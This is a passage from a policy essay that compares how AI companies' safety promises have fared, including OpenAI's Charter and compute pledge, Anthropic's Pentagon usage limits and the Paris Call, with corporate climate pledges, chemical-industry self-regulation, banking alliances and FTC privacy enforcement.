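OpenAI's 2018 Charter may contain the most drastic promise any AI company has made. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

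Nobody can directly measure the chance on which this threshold depends, and informed people disagree widely about it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but includes no test for this. OpenAI would also have to judge that the rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was ahead. Suppose OpenAI gave a careful rival a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and gave itself 65 percent. The rival would meet the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could still say that it expected to get there first.

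OpenAI also has a strong reason to avoid concluding that the conditions are met, because it would then have to give up the race its business depends on. Even if it did reach that conclusion, the Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so the rival would also have to agree to terms.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also used to include a clause about AGI, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved it. Willison (2026) traced the clause's wording from 2019 and found that it appeared to end on April 27, 2026. The companies may have dropped it for purely commercial reasons, but they did so without having to decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

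Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has abandoned the Charter's promise to stop competing or merely left it off a newer list of principles. The promise survived the company's 2025 restructuring, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode about the company's nonprofit. But *Our principles*, the list OpenAI's chief executive published in April 2026, omits it (Altman, 2026). Altman foresees periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" before proceeding, which is much weaker than a promise to stop competing. He also promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but doesn't mention this omission. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August.

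### One fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, which AI researchers need for almost every experiment, and OpenAI's other teams wanted it too.

The team was gone within a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to 20 percent. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budget meetings. Most of the sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, voted to fire Altman and lost his influence after Altman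 returned, though one said the problem had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The source gave three possible readings with very different consequences. The table shows each as a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading of the pledge | Due in each of the first three years | Due in the fourth year | Would 2% in the first year be enough? |
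|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | No |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | No |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 2% | 14% | Yes |

A New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. If that is right, OpenAI fell far short under the first two readings of the promise but could still have been on schedule under the third.

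Five US senators later asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). It added that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work throughout the company. Altman wrote on social media of "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

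The original announcement gives this reply some support, because OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence, and "safety efforts" is much broader. It could include making current products refuse harmful requests, which OpenAI would have to do anyway. If that work counts, the company could reach 20 percent without devoting any more computing power to aligning superintelligence.

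The reporting makes a strong case that OpenAI denied the team what its members had good reason to expect, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and the pledge specified an amount but not who would receive it, what uses counted toward it, or how much was due each year.

OpenAI's promise also set no consequence for breaking it. Under Anthropic's policy, the company could not release certain models until its staff finished the classifiers described earlier, so other teams had a reason to help them. OpenAI did not have to delay any launch if the Superalignment team went without chips. The team depended on a senior person to argue for it every quarter, and Kahn's sources said that Sutskever, whom it lost, was the only one with enough influence.

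### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

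In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. These dates come from a later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic had also rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, dropping its pledge to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

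Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* reports that the Pentagon argued the limits were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered these uses, and that OpenAI and xAI accepted its terms. The government also objected in principle to a supplier setting limits on the armed forces. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

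On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Neither cited any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, 2026). Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. It was the first such designation of an American company (Mayer Brown, *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect*, 2026). On March 6, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The dispute could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

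Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, and the court ruled for Anthropic in August. According to the *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026), officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticizing the government. The judge pointed out that Hegseth had just proposed applying the Defense Production Act to Anthropic, which would have implied that the company was essential to national security. The department also kept negotiating after the designation and told Anthropic, "we are very close here".

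The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law concerns suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate a product, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

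The California ruling left the second designation in place. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). A victory might come too late to recover much of the work. Constantin reports that, in September, a Pentagon official said the department had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI workload off Anthropic's models.

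Anthropic has therefore kept these two limits for more than nine months at considerable expense.

### Why Anthropic's limits held

The four promises differ in what a company had to do to get out of them.

| Promise | The way out | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ban on weapons and surveillance | Edit its own web page | Lasted more than six and a half years, then deleted |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival | Never find that the conditions hold | Never triggered |
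| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Refuse requests in routine budget decisions | Reportedly unmet for the original team; final deadline in July 2027 |
| Anthropic's two usage limits | Agree to new terms during a public dispute | Kept |

A clear prohibition seems to help, but it isn't enough. Google and Anthropic both named particular uses they would refuse, which gives staff more specific guidance than a general code of ethics. In McNamara and colleagues' experiment, such a code made no measurable difference to developers' choices. Both companies' bans lasted for years, but Google's later lapsed. Anthropic's limits were also less clear in borderline cases than they look. Katsas describes a dispute over whether they barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas military operation.

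Prohibitions are also easier to keep than promises to spend money. A company can keep a ban by turning down work when someone proposes it, whereas OpenAI's managers had to repeatedly choose Superalignment over other teams to keep their promise. Refusing any one of the team's requests for chips would not have looked like breaking it.

The contract mattered less than one might expect, because it restricted the Pentagon and left Anthropic free to waive the limits at any time, which the Pentagon wanted it to do. But the limits couldn't lapse quietly, because a customer had to ask Anthropic to drop them and Anthropic had to answer yes or no.

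At least three of the cases had staff support, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Google's employees helped bring about the 2018 pledge and OpenAI's researchers resigned over their treatment, but neither group ultimately got what it wanted. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, which suggests that giving in could have hurt Anthropic's standing among potential hires.

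Anthropic kept its limits even though they were hard to keep. Its own pause pledge is a more useful comparison, because the same leaders dropped it in the same week that they defended the limits. Anthropic justified dropping the pledge partly by arguing that pausing alone would do little good while rivals continued. Rivals were also willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, but Anthropic still refused them.

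The two decisions may still be consistent. A company trying to prevent a catastrophe can reasonably ask whether its restraint will change the outcome, but whether others will go ahead anyway matters less when the company is trying to avoid taking part in something it considers wrong. A pause could also have lasted years and threatened Anthropic's position in the whole industry, whereas the usage limits mainly put its government business at risk. These differences probably explain the decisions better than the fact that one promise was in a long framework and the other was a short list.

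It is also possible that Anthropic's leaders would have refused these uses even without the written limits. If so, the limits are a good guide to what the company will do only while its leaders hold the same views.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a recent collective promise, has few of the features that might have helped Anthropic's limits last. Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it on November 9, 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) named nine governments and nine companies, and no longer listed Sakana AI.

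The text also changed slightly. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch version adds verification.

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". That evaluation must be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives outsiders little access now could argue that it needn't give them more. The firmest promise is to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, but it has no deadline and doesn't specify when a company would have to use them.

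The signatories also commit to complying strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. This could become demanding only if those authorities adopt demanding standards. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth.

It is too early to judge whether the companies will follow through, and it may never be easy. METR could list the companies that had published nothing by the Seoul commitments' deadline, but nobody will be able to make a similar list for the Paris Call, which sets no deadlines or limits. Leaving these out didn't bring in every major developer either. Google and Meta signed the Seoul commitments, but Stanciuc found neither among the Paris signatories.

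## Climate and other environmental pledges

Unlike the Paris Call, many environmental pledges include a numerical target and a deadline, and companies have made them for decades. Researchers can therefore compare hundreds or thousands of pledges, whereas there are only a few well-known cases in AI. But companies chose their own pledges, so Downs and colleagues' selection problem applies here too.

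### What became of 1,041 companies' targets for 2020

In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang looked for the results of emissions targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020. Their main source was CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), a nonprofit to which companies report their emissions and targets. They also searched two databases for news coverage of the results.

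| Result | Companies | Share | News coverage, excluding press releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% | 14 articles |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% | 3 companies |
| No result found | 320 | 31% | None |

Of the companies that reported a result, 12 percent missed their target, but a third of all the companies reported nothing. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the researchers checked 117 of the nonreporting companies, all of which had targets for their total emissions, and found that 63 percent would have missed those targets. Including these 117 raises the failure rate from 12 to about 19 percent. If all 320 nonreporting companies failed as often, the overall rate would be about 28 percent.

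A climate target can disappear from a company's reporting. In 2017 Finnair said that by 2020 it would cut its emissions intensity, meaning emissions per unit of output, by about 17 percent from 2013 levels. Its financial statements for 2020 didn't mention that target but included two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

Even companies that told CDP they had fallen short seldom said so elsewhere. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies, and only 26 of those acknowledged the failure. Sixteen of the 26 used plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 companies issued a press release about it.

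Journalists overlooked successes almost as often as failures, so they don't seem to have been protecting companies. They may not have known when to look. Lu and colleagues suggest giving companies a set date for announcing results, as they have for earnings. AI companies are easier to follow because there are few of them. A single watchdog group caught xAI missing its own deadline.

Missing a target also seems to have had few consequences for companies. Lu and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, trading volume, shareholder proposals, the tone of news coverage or environmental ratings. With only 88 failures, they could have missed a modest effect, and investors may have known for years that a company was behind. But companies got widespread coverage and better ratings for announcing new targets. In the break-even model, a company benefits from making such a promise and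 faces almost no penalty for breaking it. The targets were precise enough for the researchers to identify failures, but hardly anyone else was checking for them.

Some of the 61 percent of companies that reported success may have chosen easy targets or saved energy to cut costs. Pandemic lockdowns also reduced many companies' emissions in 2020. The study can't separate these explanations from a real effect of the targets, because it doesn't compare the companies with similar ones that had no target.

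Stefan Reichelstein, an accounting professor at Stanford, told Columbia News Service that targets become much more credible where companies have to pay a significant price for carbon. A carbon price works even if journalists forget the target, because the company pays for every ton it fails to cut, but in that case the price constrains the company more than the target does.

### Harder targets

In *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion*, Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016) used CDP's data on carbon targets and found that companies with more difficult targets completed a higher percentage of them. Downs and colleagues' theory of treaties predicts instead that companies will keep easy promises more often than hard ones, unless the hard ones carry larger penalties.

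Their measure gives partial credit for missed targets. Suppose one company promises to cut emissions by 40 percent and cuts them by 36 percent, while another promises 5 percent and achieves 4 percent. The first completed 90 percent of its target and the second 80 percent. A simple count of broken promises would score both companies the same, even though the first company's percentage cut was nine times as large.

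A hard target may lead a company to look for bigger changes than it otherwise would, or a company may set a hard target because it already has a funded plan to replace its coal boilers. The second possibility is a serious problem for any causal claim, because companies know much more about their own plans than researchers do. The finding still counts against the simplest version of the selection theory, in which companies keep ambitious promises vague and make only trivial ones precise.

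Paying people to meet targets has had mixed results. The link between a target's difficulty and its completion was weaker where companies offered money. In *Pay for Environmental Performance*, Eccles, Ioannou and colleagues found that monetary incentives were associated with higher emissions and nonmonetary ones with lower emissions. They compared similar companies and tracked the same companies over time. They suggest that money crowds out people's desire to do good, though companies whose emissions are hardest to cut may also be the most likely to offer bonuses. Other researchers have found that environmental performance may improve when companies tie pay to it.

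### Total emissions and longer deadlines

In *Managing Carbon Aspirations*, Dahlmann, Branicki and Brammer (2017) studied how the design of a target relates to later changes in emissions at more than 1,000 companies from many countries that report to CDP. Having a target made no difference overall, but emissions fell significantly among companies whose targets called for larger cuts, had longer time frames, or covered absolute (total) emissions.

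The usual alternative to an absolute target is an intensity target like Finnair's. Suppose an airline meets its target of cutting emissions per passenger-kilometer by 17 percent while its traffic grows by 30 percent. Its total emissions still rise by about 8 percent (1.30 × 0.83 ≈ 1.08). Under an absolute target, it would have had to grow more slowly or make deeper cuts.

The two kinds of promise differ in what they cover, and a company can write either with complete precision. The targets that Dahlmann and colleagues quote show that a few words can substantially change what a company promises.

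| Company | Target | What to notice |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | Cut its production network's total carbon dioxide emissions by 30% from 1990 to 2020 | Sets an amount, a baseline and a date |
| Walmart | Run entirely on renewable energy | Sets an amount but no date, and Walmart calls the goal "aspirational" |
| Dow Chemical | Keep emissions at or below 1990 levels through 2025 | Precise, but would allow an increase if emissions were already lower |
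| Tesco | Be a zero-carbon business by 2050 without buying offsets | Rules out an easy way of meeting the target on paper |

All four fit in a sentence, as could the three features that Dahlmann and colleagues tested.

Dahlmann and colleagues argue that researchers can't observe a company's intentions, and instead use the features of its target as a sign of whether it means to change or only to impress outsiders. If that is right, the features help predict which companies will cut emissions, but the study did not set out to show that they cause the cuts. An insincere company persuaded to adopt an absolute target might not behave any better, because it could miss the target or stop reporting on it.

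They also argue that a serious target can direct and sustain people's efforts. If so, the target itself would have some effect. The finding on time frames needs careful interpretation. Deep cuts often require new plants or equipment, which take years to build, so a distant deadline may not encourage delay. That reasoning may not extend to promises for 2050. *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (2026) describes long-term net-zero targets as a distinct kind of commitment, because earlier pledges typically covered operational improvements by 2025 or 2030.

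### Vague language as a warning sign

In *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) compared precise and imprecise commitments more directly. They trained a language model to find climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports, published from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World index of large firms. "We will cut emissions by 30 percent by 2030" would be a precise commitment, and "we support the transition to a greener economy" an imprecise one. They used the term "cheap talk" for a report's tendency toward imprecise commitments.

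Companies with vaguer climate pledges tended to have faster growth in emissions and more negative news coverage. This is some of the best large-scale evidence that the wording of a promise is informative. But a company that expects its emissions to grow has reason to avoid numbers, so the vague wording may result from its plans. The study's results also depend on how well a model recognizes precise commitments, and a precise commitment can be trivial.

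A working-paper version, *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions* (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2022), found that initiatives that engage directly with particular companies reduce cheap talk, whereas voluntary disclosure frameworks remain susceptible to it. A company can give generalities more easily on a disclosure form than to an investor who asks a follow-up question.

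A 2016 study by Maas, cited by Dahlmann and colleagues, found a similar pattern in the social performance targets that S&P 500 companies used to set executives' pay. Only quantitative targets were associated with better results, and companies seemed to use qualitative ones mainly for show. Here too, companies that wanted better results may have been more willing to have them measured.

### The companies that make pledges

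*Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2025) initially examined data from 2011 to 2019, in which about 2,000 companies had reported commitments to CDP. It also examined 455 companies in the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which assesses whether a target fits international climate goals. These sample sizes come from Luohan Academy's *Do Corporate Climate Commitments have an Impact on Firm Emissions*.

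Companies that made commitments went on to reduce their emissions, but the effect on the emissions of all companies was small. Companies that committed tended to have lower emissions already, as did those with the most ambitious commitments. Bolton and Kacperczyk conclude that the commitment movements succeeded in "drawing the willing". If companies with pledges produced 10 percent of all emissions and cut theirs by a fifth, for example, the total would fall by only 2 percent. Even that figure would overstate the pledges' effect if the companies would have made some of the cuts anyway.

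Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern among US companies, whose pledges they identified from news articles using language models and human checks. In an updated abstract of *Corporate Green Pledges*, they report that companies making pledges tended to be larger and more polluting than others. Emissions fell substantially after the pledges, and the declines tended to be strongest in the most polluting industries.

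The two studies may have identified different companies because they used different sources. A news search favors large companies whose pledges interest reporters, and a large polluter's pledge is more newsworthy than a software company's. Neither study can rule out that companies announced pledges when they already expected their emissions to fall.

Bauer and colleagues also found that a company's stock price rose persistently after a pledge, which they take as a sign that investors believed the pledge. If investors are right on average, a higher stock price gives a company an incentive to make credible pledges. Yet Lu and colleagues found no significant price reaction when companies missed their targets. Investors may reward the promise without checking the result. Or they may adjust their view gradually as emissions figures arrive each year, which would make the lack of a reaction less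 worrying.

### A hundred practices without sanctions

The chemical industry once combined short principles with a long list of detailed practices, much as some AI companies do now. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, its main US trade group, responded in October 1989 with a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

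The codes covered companies' practices, such as which functions they performed and which specialists they employed, but set no limits on pollution. The pollution prevention code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices. Members set their own goals, worked at their own pace and graded themselves once a year. The program didn't require outside verification, and the association hadn't expelled any member for failing to follow the codes.

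King and Lenox tested whether members of the program cleaned up faster than other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions reports that US law requires factories to file. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but these were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a facility of a given size and industry would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level. This kept a large plant from looking dirty just because it was large.

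King and Lenox found no evidence that membership sped up improvement. In their main analysis, members improved more slowly than nonmembers when each company was compared with its part of the industry. After 1990 the rest of the industry improved faster than before, but members didn't. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn outsiders' attention toward companies that hadn't joined.

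The negative effect is less certain than the lack of a positive one. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that analysis relies on the few companies that joined or left partway through. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start, or they may have had fewer cheap improvements left to make. The study measured toxic emissions, so it can't show whether the codes prevented accidents.

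Members polluted more than comparable companies when the program began, the reverse of what Bolton and Kacperczyk found for climate pledges. The difference makes sense if companies with poor records gain more from a respectable label that nobody verifies. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because a shared code makes companies look alike to outsiders who can't see their performance.

Responsible Care is perhaps the closest precedent for AI safety frameworks, and it suggests that a long list of practices isn't enough. But it can't show whether a detailed document works better than a short one, because every member adopted both. It also can't show whether codes with firm limits on pollution would have worked better, even without sanctions.

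As a contrast, King and Lenox describe the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear companies regulated one another. A book by Joseph Rees credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator's role may not fully explain the reduced risk. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from outsiders who know what is happening inside. The chemical industry later moved in that direction. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program that third parties verified.

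### Self-policing under inspection

Under a US Environmental Protection Agency program, facilities could commit to policing their own compliance with the law. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) describes an early paper in which Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found a clear benefit among facilities with clean records but none among those with worse records.

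*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when facilities keep their commitments to self-regulate, using compliance practices and results at US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had often broken the rules before.

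The finding on threats doesn't contradict King and Lenox's call for penalties, because they were discussing what happens after a company breaks a promise, while Short and Toffel's result concerns the pressure on a facility when it makes one. A manager who signs to get rid of an inspector may have little interest in the program afterward. Short and Toffel think self-policing can draw on a facility's own wish to comply but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

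Again, the facilities weren't threatened at random. Regulators may threaten the facilities they expect to behave badly, and those that volunteer without a threat may have better managers. Either would produce the same pattern even if the threat itself did no harm.

The earlier paper also found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that promised to police themselves. That is a sensible use of limited inspectors when facilities keep the promise. But close scrutiny was one of the conditions under which facilities followed through, so inspecting them less in return for a promise may weaken their reason to keep it. An AI company that uses its framework to argue against outside oversight would create the same problem.

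### How a banking alliance came apart

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance shows that a collective promise can collapse when membership becomes a liability. Banks founded it in 2021 with United Nations support. Members had to put their lending on a path to net zero by 2050 and align it with limiting global warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that the alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak.

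Members began leaving in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. ESG Dive (2025) reported that US banks left first, followed by Canadian banks and then others.

The alliance tried to keep its members by asking less of them. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports that in April 2025 it issued guidance giving banks more flexibility on climate targets. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure of* (2025) reports that it also dropped one of its membership requirements. Members kept leaving. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that on October 3 the alliance announced its remaining members had voted to end it as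 a membership organization, and it closed immediately. Its guidance stayed online for banks to use.

Rosendorff and Milner's model helps explain why loosening the rules failed. An escape clause eases a member's obligations, but the banks' legal risk came from membership itself, so looser rules did not remove it. Leaving removed the risk and carried no formal penalty.

A parallel group for investment firms, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, survived by giving up its central promise. It suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October it announced that it would no longer ask members to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

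Many banks left the alliance but kept their own targets. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that Wells Fargo abandoned its 2030 and 2050 goals, while the other five major US banks kept theirs. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, considers those targets too weak, so keeping them may not have required much. The banks could also keep individual targets without appearing to coordinate with competitors.

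The case can't show how much the alliance changed the banks' lending, and the political pressure on it was unusual. But it is relevant to AI companies' hopes of slowing down together. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules also limit how far a trade association can punish its members, and a joint promise by AI companies to delay their models could raise similar questions. A promise that depends on what rivals do, as Anthropic's now does, avoids a formal agreement, but each company then has less control over whether its promise ever applies.

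### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Environmental pledges resemble AI safety commitments in several ways. Companies make them voluntarily, choose the terms and mostly report on their own compliance. Keeping them can mean losing business to a competitor.

The largest difference between climate pledges and safety frameworks is how easily results can be measured. A company can add up its emissions every year, and a ton of carbon dioxide is the same amount at every company. No comparable unit exists for how well a safeguard protects a model. A company can count the attacks that its filters blocked in a test, but the result depends on who attacked and how hard they tried, and next year's model may need a new test. Researchers could estimate what had happened to climate targets that companies stopped mentioning, but they couldn't do so for an abandoned promise to keep risks low.

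Partial success is also worth less in AI. A company that achieves 80 percent of a promised emissions cut has prevented most of the pollution it said it would, but a company that completes 80 percent of a security plan may have left open the gap that a thief needs. Ioannou and colleagues' measure credits partial completion, so it would be misleading for many safeguards.

Much of the environmental evidence exists only because governments required companies to disclose data. King and Lenox wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is probably one of them, because AI companies choose when and how to disclose much of their safety evidence.

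Some AI promises could produce better data. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power resembled an emissions target because it named an amount and a period. If OpenAI had published how much computing power it used each year and for what, outsiders could have seen whether it was on schedule. An agreed way of counting computing power would also have settled much of the dispute over what the pledge covered, as it does for carbon. However, the results for 2020 suggest that someone would still have had to check the number.

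## Privacy promises and their enforcement

In the United States, companies can largely choose what to promise about privacy, as with climate targets, but a government agency can punish them for breaking those promises. Companies that missed their 2020 climate targets lost little, partly because hardly anyone was checking. This makes privacy the closest precedent for enforcing AI companies' safety frameworks.

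In the mid-1990s, US policymakers chose to rely on disclosure rather than regulate most online data practices directly, according to *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020). Companies would disclose, mostly voluntarily, what they did with people's data, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would check that the disclosures were accurate. California has required commercial websites to post a privacy policy since 2004, and separate federal laws cover children, health care and finance, but companies otherwise kept much of their choice about what to promise.

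### What counts as deception

Under the FTC's (1983) policy statement, a company acts deceptively if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the misleading point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company actually deceived anyone.

The table applies this test to a common phrase and to an invented promise.

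| | "We value your privacy" | "We delete your data within 30 days after you close your account" |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company claim? | Almost anything | Exactly what the sentence states |
| Would a breach mislead a reasonable consumer? | Hard to show, because few people would rely on the phrase | Yes, if the company keeps the data longer |
| Is the claim material? | The FTC might need evidence | The FTC presumes that express claims are material |

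The FTC generally ignores puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. But vague language doesn't always protect a company. When one advertiser called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC refused to treat the phrase as puffery because it made the advertiser's other exaggerated claims more believable. A company also can't count on fine print to correct a misleading headline.

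The same test could apply to parts of a safety framework. Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months is an express claim, and anyone could check whether a report had appeared. It would be harder to argue that the promise matters to someone choosing a chatbot, who has probably never read the framework. But the FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also considers claims material if they significantly involve safety. It would have a much weaker case against a company whose framework only lists what the company "may" do.

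Deception law has two weaknesses as a way of enforcing voluntary promises. It punishes misleading statements, so a company can reduce its risk by promising less, as Downs and colleagues' theory of treaties would predict. It also does little to stop a company from openly changing a promise before breaking it, at least for customers who arrive after the change.

### Facebook under the 2012 order

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that its privacy settings were deceptive. Users could limit their posts and profile details to friends, but if a friend installed an app, Facebook could still share that information with the app's developer. Users could block this only on a separate page about apps, which people who didn't use apps had no reason to open.

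The settlement produced a 20-year order, and seven years later the government sued Facebook for violating it. The table draws on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019).

| Duty under the 2012 order | What Facebook did, according to the government |
|---|---|
| Not to misrepresent how users can control their privacy | Removed a warning about friends' apps from its settings page about four months after the order took effect, while still sharing the data |
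| Not to misrepresent what outsiders can access | Announced in 2014 that developers would lose access to friends' data, but let dozens keep it, some until June 2018 |
| To maintain a "reasonably designed" privacy program | Let the money that developers brought in influence how it enforced its rules against them |
| To obtain an independent assessment every two years | Never told the assessor about this uneven enforcement |

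The government alleged that Facebook repeated the conduct behind the original case almost immediately after agreeing to stop. The order was quite specific about what Facebook couldn't misrepresent, so vague wording doesn't explain the alleged breaches. Facebook did obtain the assessments, which were the easiest of these duties for outsiders to check. Burnat and Davidson's model predicts this kind of visible compliance.

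Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019) explains how the FTC arrived at the range it sought. The FTC counted about 900 million views of pages that contained allegedly deceptive statements and treated each view as a violation, so the settlement came to about $5.56 per view. It could do this because it could identify particular statements and count their views, but it would have had no similar way to count how often a privacy program was unreasonable.

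The penalty was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue. But a penalty deters only a company that expects it. The FTC's previous record civil penalty was $168 million, or about 0.3 percent of that revenue, so Facebook had little reason to expect one 30 times as large when it removed the warning in 2012. Companies have had more reason to fear the FTC since 2019, although the settlement also released Facebook and its officers from all claims that they had violated the order before June 12 of that year.

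### Two assessors, two findings

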